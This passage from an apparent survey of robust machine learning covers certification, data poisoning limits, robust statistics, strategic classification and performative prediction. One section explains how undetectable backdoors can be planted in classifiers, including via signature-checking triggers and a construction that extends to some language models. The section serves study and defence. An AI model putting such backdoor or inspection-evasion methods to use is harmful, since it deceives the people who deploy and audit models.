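Neural networks are harder to check. In a common type, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise. Once we fix which units are on, the network is linear and easy to check. Exact verification methods use a solver to search every pattern of on and off units for a version of the input that changes the answer. Each unit that can switch within U(x) doubles the number of patterns, so 30 such units give more than a billion. Solvers can rule out many patterns at once, but Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had worked beyond about 100,000 units, and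 that networks of this size needed special training that limited what they could learn.

Bounding methods are faster but may fail to certify a safe input. Many calculate a range for each unit, layer by layer. Suppose an input value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two hidden units both pass it on unchanged, and the output is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The output is always 0.1. A method that keeps only a separate range for each unit ignores that the two units always have the same value, so it calculates an output range of −0.1 to 0.3. If a negative output would mean a different answer, the method cannot certify the input. In deep networks, this overestimate grows from layer to layer. In 2019, none of these methods was feasible for networks large enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

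### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues build a smoothed classifier from the network, so they don't have to analyse the network itself. They add noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to each pixel value and have the network classify the noisy image. They repeat this many times, and the smoothed classifier returns the most frequent answer.

With two classes, let p be the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. The vote is then the same for every input within a distance of

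R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. With more classes, the radius is half of σ times the difference between Φ⁻¹ for the winner's probability and Φ⁻¹ for the runner-up's.

The proof is based on the worst case among all networks that give the winning answer on 90% of the noisy copies. The easiest of these to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, so the input moves straight towards the boundary. For 90% of the noise to fall on the near side, the boundary must lie 1.28σ from the input. If the attacker moves the input by a distance r, the share on the near side falls to Φ(1.28 − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is below 1.28σ. The proof assumes nothing else about the network, and a larger radius would be false for the flat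 boundary, so no better guarantee is possible from the 90% figure alone.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 255 brightness levels, an attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 can change one value by 163 levels, 100 values by 16 each, or 1,000 values by 5 each. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a change spread evenly over the whole picture is less than half a level per value. The noise that produces the guarantee typically moves the picture by a distance of 194 when σ = 0.5, about 300 times the attacker's limit. A network has to learn to recognise such grainy images, which lowers its accuracy. At this noise level, the ImageNet classifier was right on 57% of unaltered images and certifiably right at radius 1.0 on 37%.

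Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to find a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, because the sample might by chance have missed a few copies that would have got a different answer. An answer without a certificate needs only 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds, but the vote was then too close to call on 12% of images at σ = 0.25, so the system abstained on them. An attacker can force the system to abstain with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius that leaves the vote nearly even.

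The certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer won't change within the radius, even if that answer is wrong. A classifier that labels every image a dog therefore has an unlimited radius. The certificate also covers only small distances. Shifting a detailed photograph by one pixel can alter thousands of values while making no difference to a viewer. The spammers who covered explicit images with a coloured rectangle made much larger changes. A 50-by-50-pixel rectangle that changes every value it covers by half the scale moves the image by a distance of 43, nearly 70 times the radius in the example.

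### Which classes are robustly learnable

A certificate applies to one input, so it doesn't show whether training on ordinary i.i.d. examples will lead to low robust error on new ones. The usual argument from VC dimension fails for robust error because it relies on the number of ways a hypothesis class can label given points, while robust error also depends on how the class labels everything in the sets around them.

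*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows how much the two can differ. A version of its construction has 3,000 points, all with the correct label "yes". Every rule in the class labels all of these points correctly, but has a weak spot next to each of exactly 1,000 of them, where an attacker can move the input to get a "no". The class contains a rule for every choice of 1,000 points, no two rules share a weak spot, and the VC dimension of the class is at most 1.

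Suppose the data come from only 2,000 of the 3,000 points, and one rule has all its weak spots next to the other 1,000. This rule has a robust error of zero. A learner with 1,000 training examples can avoid rules with weak spots next to the points in its sample, but at least 2,000 other points remain, and at least half of them will occur in use. The examples don't indicate which ones, so on average about 500 or more of the chosen rule's weak spots will be next to points in use, which means a robust error of at least 25%. By joining such constructions for ever larger samples, Montasser and colleagues obtain a single class of VC dimension 1 that no learner can robustly learn with any amount of data if it must choose a rule from the class.

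Answering "yes" everywhere would solve the example, but that rule is not in the class. Learners that may output predictors outside the class are called improper, and the paper's main theorem is that they can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the sets U(x) are. The method combines rules from the class by majority vote. It trains each rule on a small part of the data so that it is right on all permitted versions of those examples, and gives more weight to versions that earlier rules got wrong. It continues until the majority is right on every permitted version of every training example. In the construction above, this works because the rules fail on different inputs, so the others outvote the one that fails.

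The number of examples this requires grows with the product of the VC dimension d and the dual VC dimension. For linear rules this product is of order d², but for some classes the dual VC dimension is exponential in d. The method also requires knowing U(x) and finding rules that are correct everywhere in it, which may be computationally infeasible. Later in this line of work, Montasser characterises robust learnability more exactly and studies learners that can access the permitted changes only by running an attack program.

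### The limit on corrupted training data

Poisoning calls for a different kind of limit, because an attacker who may write training examples has no need to keep them close to real ones. In the malicious noise model, which Valiant introduced in 1985, each training example is genuine with probability 1 − η. With probability η, an adversary who knows everything about the learner chooses both the input and its label. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches

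ε/(1 + ε).

For ε = 5%, this limit is about 4.8%. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) derives it by constructing two situations that produce identical data. For example, suppose 5% of the mail a firm's spam filter handles is in Portuguese, and that mail is either all spam or all legitimate. The attacker writes 476 of the 10,000 training examples. About 5% of the 9,524 genuine examples, or 476, are Portuguese messages with the correct label. The attacker's 476 examples are also Portuguese messages, but with the wrong label. Whichever label is correct, the firm ends up with 476 Portuguese messages marked "spam" and 476 marked "legitimate". With either answer, the filter may be wrong about all Portuguese mail, and more data would not break the tie.

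Accidental errors do much less harm than deliberate ones. If 4.8% of labels flip at random, only about 24 of 500 Portuguese messages are mislabeled, so the majority label is still correct. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that, with enough data, many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy when labels flip at random at any rate below one half, whereas the share of adversarial noise essentially sets a minimum error.

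The argument assumes that the filter gives a fixed answer. A filter that tosses a coin for each Portuguese message would be wrong about 2.5% of all mail in both situations. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) proves that randomising can halve the error in this way for every class of finite VC dimension. The best error for randomised classifiers is ½ η/(1 − η), so an average error of 5% remains achievable until the corrupted share reaches about 9.1%. Blanc also treats a stronger adversary, who sees the whole sample before replacing a share η of it. Here randomising reduces the best error that holds for all distributions from 2η to 1.5η, or from 8% to 6% when η is 4%. No fixed rule can match the randomised filter's worst-case error, though users may dislike a filter that treats two identical messages differently.

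Tolerating a noise rate close to the limit takes a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that if the noise rate is Δ below ε/(1 + ε), a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. Ignoring constants, a linear rule on 100 word counts with ε = 5% needs about 10,600 examples at one percentage point below the limit and about 151,000 at a tenth of a point. Computing time also restricts how much noise a learner can tolerate. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, a general way to make an efficient learner tolerant of malicious noise works only up to a rate of roughly log(s)/s, where s is the number of examples the learner needs without noise. For s = 10,000, that is about 0.1%. For linear rules, researchers have found efficient methods that tolerate more noise, but only under particular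 kinds of input distribution.

### How false points move an average

Ordinary training can fail at corruption rates far below these limits because it averages over the training examples, and a single extreme example can move an average by any amount. Suppose 1,000 messages have a mean length of 200 words, and someone adds one message of a million words. The mean rises to about 1,200, but the median, the middle value when the messages are sorted by length, hardly moves. For data that follow a bell curve, the median's error is at most proportional to the corrupted share, however extreme the false points are.

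Taking the median of each feature separately works poorly when data has many features. Suppose 5% of the points are false and have enormous values in every feature. Each median then moves by about 0.066 standard deviations. The total error grows with the square root of the number of features, so with 10,000 features it reaches 6.6 standard deviations. The Tukey median, a different generalisation, is a point that lies near the middle of the data from every direction. Its error does not grow with the number of features, but computing it is intractable in general.

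Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that removing outliers one at a time doesn't work either. With 10,000 independent features of standard deviation 1, genuine points are typically about 100 units from the mean. An attacker can move the mean by 5 units by placing 5% of the points at that distance, all in one direction. Each of these points looks normal if judged by its distance from the centre.

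Together, the false points stand out because they stretch the data in their common direction, raising the variance there from 1 to about 476. In general, if a share ε of the points moves the mean by δ, those points must lie on average at least δ/ε from the true mean in that direction, which adds about δ²/ε to the variance. With 5% false points, a shift of 0.5 adds about 5 to the variance. False points scattered in random directions may be impossible to identify, but they don't need to be removed because their effects on the mean largely cancel out.

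The filtering method is based on this relation. It calculates the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance in that direction is about what it would be for clean data, the ordinary mean must be accurate, and the algorithm stops. Otherwise it removes or down-weights points that lie unusually far out in that direction and repeats the calculation. It inevitably removes some genuine points, but it can be designed to remove more false ones than genuine ones.

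For bell-curve data, the resulting error is of order ε√ln(1/ε), whatever the number of features. With 5% corruption (ε = 0.05), this is about 0.09 standard deviations, ignoring constants, compared with 6.6 for the median of each feature. No method can reduce the error below order ε, even with unlimited data, because the attacker can make two slightly different bell curves look the same. The method also needs on the order of d/ε² points, where d is the number of features, which is four million in the example.

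*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) shows that filtering still works if we assume only that the genuine data have limited variance in every direction. The error is then of order √ε, or about 0.22 in the example. Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If a firm's mean order value depends on a few very large orders that make up less than a share ε of the data, an attacker can replace them without leaving a statistical trace. Filtering may also remove rare but genuine customers for the same reason it removes false ones.

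### Voting between separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) shows how to certify that a classifier's answer for a particular patient or message is safe from poisoning. The method works with any type of classifier, including deep networks. Robust means and the malicious noise results don't give this guarantee for individual answers, because they only protect an average or limit an average error.

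One defense against manipulated training data divides the training set into k parts, trains one classifier on each part, and lets the classifiers vote. A fixed function of each example's content determines its part, so adding or deleting one example affects only one part and changes at most one vote. Suppose that of 1,200 classifiers, 900 read a digit as a 7 and 200 as a 1. Each addition or deletion can at most turn one vote for 7 into a vote for 1, which narrows the lead of 700 by two. The answer therefore stays 7 if the attacker adds or deletes fewer than 350 examples, whatever they contain. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part.

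More parts mean more votes for an attacker to overturn, but each classifier has less training data. The table gives the number of changes the method can withstand on at least half of the test images while still answering correctly. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes.

| Data set | Training examples | Parts | Certified changes | Accuracy without attack |
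|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |

Digits are easy enough to learn from 50 examples per classifier. Each classifier is right only 77% of the time, but their vote is right 96% of the time. For photographs, even 1,000 examples per classifier are too few for a good result, and the certificate covers only 0.02% of the training set. If the attacker can change labels but not images, each classifier can safely learn from all the images without their labels. The certificate for CIFAR-10 then rises to 392 false labels, with 89% accuracy.

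*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each example to train several classifiers, assigned according to a fixed plan. There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task requires at least n clean examples, a training set of N examples can withstand only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, voting among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data is optimal up to a constant factor, provided that each classifier learns from as little data as possible. With 60,000 training examples, a task that requires 50 clean examples could then withstand about 1,200 poisoned ones, while a task that requires 10,000 could withstand only about six.

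These certificates assume that the input is unaltered. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that they also stop backdoor attacks if the attacker's pattern would have no effect on a model trained on clean data. A change that fools even a clean model is evasion, and voting between parts gives no guarantee against it. The certificate also doesn't help once the attacker exceeds the certified number of false examples. The spammer with several hundred accounts who clicks "not spam" can submit more than 448 false examples in an afternoon, so a provider would also have to limit how much each person can contribute.

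### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Everything so far assumes that whoever trains the model is honest. But many organisations buy their models, and the seller controls the model itself. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the hypothetical example of a bank that orders a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on its own data and finds it accurate. But the seller has built in a backdoor and, for a fee, tells applicants how to change a few insignificant digits in their applications so that the classifier approves them.

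One backdoor construction uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. The seller adds a routine to the classifier that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. The routine changes the classifier's output only if the signature is valid, which practically never happens on an ordinary application. To activate the backdoor, the seller signs the application and writes the signature into its insignificant digits.

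Anyone who could find an application on which the original and altered classifiers differ would have forged a signature. A bank that can only submit inputs and see the answers therefore cannot detect the backdoor, provided that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Their existence is the weakest assumption commonly used in cryptography. Seeing altered applications also doesn't help other people produce their own. A bank that inspected the program might notice the routine for checking signatures, but it still could not activate the backdoor.

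A second construction, which also withstands inspection, applies to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random, so that training adjusts only the output weights. An honest seller draws the hidden weights from a bell curve, while a dishonest one uses a distribution with a regular pattern along a secret direction. Adding a secret vector to any input then reverses the sign of every hidden unit, and with it the decision. A bank that could distinguish these weights from honest ones could also solve lattice problems on which much of post-quantum cryptography relies. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the alteration can obtain the secret vector by subtracting one from the other. For a more common type of network with one hidden layer, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction that relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data.

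The seller tampers only with the random numbers, so even a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would not rule out the backdoor, unless the bank supplied the random numbers or could verify their source. Further training by the bank may not remove the backdoor either. The paper shows how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

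Suppose a training algorithm always produced perfectly robust classifiers. If a seller can plant an undetectable backdoor in its output, no efficient test can distinguish the robust classifier from the backdoored one, in which a small change to any input can cause an error. No efficient inspection can therefore establish that a model from an untrusted seller is robust. Randomised smoothing avoids this particular problem because its certificate applies to the vote and holds for any network, even one that was built maliciously. But a seller who knows the noise level σ can design a backdoor that requires larger changes. The seller can also make the network wrong on a chosen input and everything around it, so the vote is certified as stable even though it is wrong.

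These results rest on cryptographic assumptions, so a bank with unlimited computing power could still find the backdoors. For certain deep networks, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs backdoors that no test can detect, even with unlimited computing power and full access to the weights. The paper contrasts this with a 2024 construction that extends to some language models but uses a form of program obfuscation that is still far too inefficient for practical use. These theorems rule out a general test that would prove a commercial model has no backdoor, but they don't show that any given model contains one.

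### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove backdoors without first detecting them, using an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for addition gives wrong results on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three answers are right more than 60% of the time, so the most frequent result over many repetitions with different values of u is almost certainly correct.

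The same approach works for a model if the true labels follow a simple pattern. Suppose the labels are numbers that depend almost linearly on the input, and a user wants a prediction for an input x* that an attacker may have chosen. The defender draws two random points that lie on a straight line with x*, gets the model's predictions there, and extrapolates linearly from them to x*. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median of the results. The points are drawn so that each one, taken by itself, is a typical input. A model with good average accuracy is nearly always right on typical inputs, so the attacker's changes at or around x* don't matter. Smoothing, by contrast, uses the model's predictions only in the neighbourhood of x*, which the attacker may have corrupted.

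The defender needs no labelled data for this, and the number of queries to the model doesn't depend on the number of features. But extending a line magnifies errors. With n features, guaranteeing predictions to within δ requires a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. For 100 features and a tolerance of 1, the model must usually be accurate to within 0.0005. An improved version reduces this loss of accuracy if the noise in the true labels is random.

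For yes-or-no features, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give an algorithm that cleans an entire model when the true labels are close to a function with only a few strong components, such as a shallow decision tree. The algorithm uses the suspect model only to identify the important components and estimates the size of each one from honest data. Any accurate model leads to the same list of components, so the attacker cannot influence the result. A defender with enough honest data could always train a new model instead, but cleaning the suspect one sometimes takes fewer resources.

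Both methods assume that typical inputs are spread evenly over a known region, which is not true of loan applications or photographs. The defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy with a modest number of fresh labelled examples, but usually has to assume that the true labels have the required form. If they don't, the backdoor may survive the cleaning.

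## Theory of people who respond to the model

Guarantees for robust classifiers assume a limit on how far an attacker will alter an input. People with something to gain have such a limit, because they won't make changes that lose them more than they gain. A spammer won't change a message so much that it no longer sells anything, and a loan applicant won't spend more on a better credit score than the loan is worth. An operator who knows these trade-offs can predict how people will respond to a model and allow for it in advance.

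When people respond to a model, every retraining changes the data again. Methods for slowly drifting data do not account for this, because they assume that the data changes independently of the model.

### Spam filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between the filter's operator and a spammer. The operator loses a little from each missed spam message and much more from each blocked legitimate one. The spammer gains 20 units from each spam message that gets through, but loses some for every change made to a message. In the simplest version, the spammer can only add words and loses one unit for each.

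The filter is a standard type called naive Bayes. It scores each word by how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total is too high. The spammer's best response is to add the lowest-scoring words until the message just passes, unless that would take more than 20 words. An improved filter counters this by working out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into the one that arrived. It adds their probabilities to the probability that the spammer wrote the message as it stands. This makes a message suspicious if it passes only narrowly because of a few very low-scoring words.

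Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The plain filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer reacted and all 481 afterwards. The improved filter missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the plain filter missed 408 and the improved filter missed 164.

The improved filter does so well because it is built with exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and reasoning. Dalvi and colleagues concede that such knowledge is unlikely in practice, though each side could make a rough guess about the other. When they continued the game for more rounds, it never settled. The innocent words that the spammer added became typical of spam, so the next filter penalised them and the spammer dropped them. The filter after that treated them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to using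 them.

### Publishing the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applied similar reasoning to people who are not attackers. In its example of school admissions, the number of books in the parents' home predicts a child's success at school, but if schools selected on it, parents could fill their homes with unread books. In the model, the designer publishes a decision rule, and each applicant then changes their features if the gain exceeds the cost. The designer knows the costs and wants to classify applicants correctly by their original features. Unlike in the spam game, where only spammers alter their messages, qualified applicants can respond too.

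Suppose a bank's applicants have credit scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with a true score of at least 50 will repay. A loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant. For $100, an applicant can raise the score by one point without becoming more likely to repay, for instance by shifting debt between accounts. Applicants will therefore raise their scores by up to 10 points if that gets them the loan. With a cut-off of 50, everyone with a true score of at least 40 gets a loan, so the bank wrongly accepts the 10% of applicants with true scores between 40 and 50. If the bank raises the cut-off to 60, only applicants with true scores of at least 50 will pay to reach it, so the bank makes no errors.

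The same idea works with many features if each combination of features can be assigned a number and the cost of moving from one combination to another is the difference between their numbers, as with books. The best rule is then a cut-off on that number, so the designer only has to find the cut-off. Hardt and colleagues prove that their algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the best accuracy any rule can achieve once applicants respond, even if the true rule is too complex to learn efficiently. That best accuracy may still be low if the features are easy to fake. For general cost functions, they prove that even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, which means no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP.

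### Gaming, improvement and who pays

A cut-off of 60 is right only if the extra points are not evidence that an applicant will repay. If applicants raise their scores by paying off debts, and this makes them as likely to repay as anyone else with the new score, the bank should keep the cut-off at 50. Applicants who start between 40 and 50 would then pay off debts, get their loans and repay them. They would not find the effort worthwhile with a cut-off of 60.

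In both cases, the bank at first sees a large group of applicants with scores of exactly 50. Improvement produces covariate shift, because the scores change but their relationship to repayment doesn't. Gaming produces concept drift, because a score of 50 no longer predicts repayment. The bank needs repayment records to tell the two cases apart.

Even where the stricter rule is accurate, it burdens qualified people. Applicants with true scores between 50 and 60 used to get the loan without any effort, and now spend $500 on average to reach the cut-off. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) makes the same point with an example that also starts from a cut-off of 50. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines the "social burden" of a rule as the expected cost to a qualified person of being accepted. At the bank this is $100, since a fifth of qualified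 applicants spend an average of $500, and the bank's accuracy figures don't include it.

Raising a score also costs some people more than others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models groups with different costs, and compares them to students whose access to test preparation depends on income and race. If one group of applicants has to pay $200 per point, its members can raise their scores by only five points, and a cut-off of 60 excludes qualified members with true scores between 50 and 55. A cut-off of 55 would admit all the qualified members of this group and no one else from it, but it would also admit members of the other group with true scores as low as 45.

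### When applicants do not respond as predicted

The bank's calculation depends on knowing how far applicants will move. The table shows the share of all applicants the bank misclassifies if it misjudges that distance.

| How applicants respond | Cut-off 50 | Cut-off 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 0% | 10% wrongly rejected |
| Half move up to 10 points | 5% wrongly accepted | 5% wrongly rejected |
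| All move up to 10 points | 10% wrongly accepted | 0% |
| All move up to 20 points | 20% wrongly accepted | 10% wrongly accepted |

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calls the wrongful rejections "over-defence" and the failure to allow for larger moves "under-defence". It attributes both to known habits of human judgement. People who weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain may not try for a loan that would be worth the effort, while people who misjudge their chances may do more than they need to.

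The method can still work when its assumptions about the cost of gaming are wrong. Hardt and colleagues deliberately gave the algorithm the wrong costs in a test on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It was still more accurate than a standard linear classifier, even when there was only a little gaming. However, a formula generated the spammers' responses, so the test measured tolerance to errors in the costs, not to irrational behaviour.

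Later work drops the assumption of known costs. In *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020), applicants arrive one at a time and change their features in response to the current rule, and the learner must find a linear rule without knowing what those changes cost. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies costs that are uncertain and depend on the rule. For example, a bank's new cut-off might attract firms that sell cheap ways to reach it.

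### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) assign to each model θ a distribution D(θ), which produces the data once that model is in use, without modelling individual motives. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains, this replaces assumptions about what people want with an assumption that the data distribution changes smoothly with the model. The framework includes both strategic classification and cases where nobody is trying to influence the model. For example, if a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, the higher payments make default more likely.

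A video platform may show a video more prominently if its model predicts that people will watch it for longer. Suppose people watch for an average of 10 + 0.5θ minutes when the model predicts θ minutes. If the first model predicts 0, the platform observes an average of 10 and retrains the model to predict 10. It then observes 15, and after the next retraining 17.5. The predictions approach 20, and each retraining halves the remaining distance. A prediction of 20 is correct, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

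The outcome depends on the factor that multiplies θ.

| Average outcome | Successive predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5θ | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | converges to 20 |
| 10 − 0.5θ | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | converges to 6.67 |
| 10 + θ | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | grows steadily |
| 10 + 1.5θ | 0, 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | grows faster and faster |
| 10 − 1.5θ | 0, 10, −5, 17.5, −16.25 | swings more and more widely |

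A negative factor describes self-defeating predictions, as when a traffic app sends so many drivers to an empty road that the road fills up. With a factor of 1.5, a stable point exists at −20, but retraining moves the prediction away from it. With a factor of exactly one, there is no stable point. Nobody can watch a video for an unlimited time, so the real relationship must stop being linear at some point.

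Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the greatest average distance that examples move per unit of change in the model. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β measures how much its slope can change when the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error in the video example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that the factor lies between −1 and 1.

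The condition is tight, because retraining can fail to converge whenever ε reaches γ/β. Retraining can also fail when the response is abrupt. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0, with a squared error of 1 every time, while a constant prediction of one half would have an error of 0.25.

The theorem doesn't cover the bank's cut-off, because a loss of 0 or 1 has no smooth curve. In *Performative Prediction*, a review of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) report that retraining against perfectly strategic people converges under natural conditions on costs, but that no stable point exists once some share of people don't respond. To see how this happens, suppose half of the bank's applicants never adjust their scores, and the bank changes its cut-off by whole points. At a cut-off of 50, the applicants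 scoring exactly 50 are mostly gamers who default, so retraining raises the cut-off to 51. The gamers follow, and the cut-off rises to 52 and then 53. By then a higher cut-off would turn away too many honest applicants, so retraining returns it to 50 and the cycle repeats. This example even assumes that the bank learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which real lenders rarely do.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining with credit data on 18,357 people, who could adjust three of their ten features. Retraining converged within a few rounds when people's response to the model was weak and diverged when it was strong. A variant that adjusts the model only slightly each time also converged for weak responses, although none of the tested settings met the theorem's condition for its convergence. The condition can therefore be stricter than a particular case requires.

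### A stable model and the best model

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. Suppose a platform has two equally common types of visitor. The model predicts that the first type will click on an item with probability ½ + θ and the second with probability ½ − θ. The true probabilities are ½ + (0.1 + 0.3θ) and ½ − (0.1 + 0.3θ), because visitors partly follow the predictions.

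| | Stable model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| Predicted clicks, first type | 64.3% | 75% |
| Actual clicks, first type | 64.3% | 67.5% |
| Average squared error | 0.2296 | 0.2250 |

The best model's prediction is too high, but it makes visitors behave more predictably, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Retraining would lower the prediction, because the new data would show 67.5%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish "learning" (fitting current behaviour) from "steering" (changing behaviour so that it is easier to predict). "Best" refers only to the platform's prediction error, and visitors may not benefit. In the video example, if random variation around the average is the same for every θ, the platform gains nothing by steering, and the stable and best predictions are both 20.

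Perdomo and colleagues prove that the parameters of stable and best models differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Retraining therefore comes close to the best model when people respond only weakly. Finding the best model is much harder if they respond strongly, because the operator can observe a model's effect only by deploying it, and a series of small improvements may end at a model that is only locally best.

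### Strong feedback and outside change

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge however strong the feedback is. With squared error and a penalty of δθ², each new prediction is the observed average divided by 1 + δ. For the average 10 + 1.5θ and δ = 1, the predictions are 0, 5, 8.75, 11.6 and so on towards 20. But when the model predicts 20, people watch for 40 minutes, so the stable prediction is half the actual watching time. If the feedback factor is the same for all videos, the model can still rank them correctly, because its predictions remain proportional to the part of watching time that doesn't depend on the model.

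Hardt also shows how to skip most of the retraining. From the predictions 0, 10 and 15, the platform can calculate the factor as (15 − 10)/(10 − 0) = 0.5 and go straight to 20. This works only if nothing else changes. If the model-independent part rises from 10 to 12 minutes before the second observation, the platform observes 17 instead of 15. It then calculates a factor of 0.7 and a stable prediction of 33, but the correct stable prediction is 24.

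The original theory excludes such outside changes because it assumes that the same model always produces the same data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) covers a mix of data that respond to the model and data that change for other reasons. Outside data can help retraining converge. Suppose that when the model predicts θ minutes of watch time, half of the viewers watch for an average of 10 + 1.5θ minutes, while the other half average 10 minutes regardless of the prediction. The overall average is then 10 + 0.75θ, and retraining converges to 40. But feedback also amplifies outside changes. If the second group's average rises by two minutes, the stable prediction rises by four.

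Lee and Zrnic prove that, if the combined feedback is weak enough, the total extra loss from retraining is at most proportional to the initial distance from the stable model plus the total distance the stable model moves afterwards. Retraining therefore keeps up with slow outside change. When the outside data fluctuate unpredictably, each new model fits conditions that have already passed, and the bound is too large to guarantee much.

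A test score can also mislead when people respond to predictions. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds for predictions that affect the people in the sample, the wider population or both. In the worst case, an app's current users do what it predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the data the operator can collect.

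A prediction can also help prevent the outcome it predicts. Wisconsin schools use an early warning system that predicts which pupils will drop out. If a warning leads to help and the pupil graduates, the prediction looks like an error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how evaluators can estimate such effects by treating the prediction as an input to a second model, which predicts the outcome. Evaluators need a record of every prediction and a way to separate the prediction's effect from that of the pupil's other data. Random variation in the predictions can make this separation possible, but a school may be unwilling to randomise its warnings. Separation can also be possible without randomness, for instance if the system gives only a few distinct outputs, such as "high risk" and "low risk".

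## Experiments on how models age

The theorems so far describe how much harm a change in the data can do. To measure how much it typically does, researchers train a model on dated records up to a chosen day and test it on later ones, as if an operator had installed the model on that day and never updated it.

### Replaying 20,000 deployments

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested how four types of model age, using 32 data sets from four fields. The models predicted the next day's temperature or humidity in Basel, patients' waits at four outpatient facilities, departure delays at 15 US airports, or the next day's closing price of 11 shares. The four types were ridge regression (a linear rule with a penalty on large weights), random forests and gradient boosting (two ways of combining many decision trees), and a neural network.

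Vela and colleagues simulated 20,000 deployments, each starting on a random date with a model trained on the preceding year of data. They tested each model after a random delay and divided its squared error by its error at the time of training. The ratio is 1 if the model has not aged and 2 if its error has doubled.

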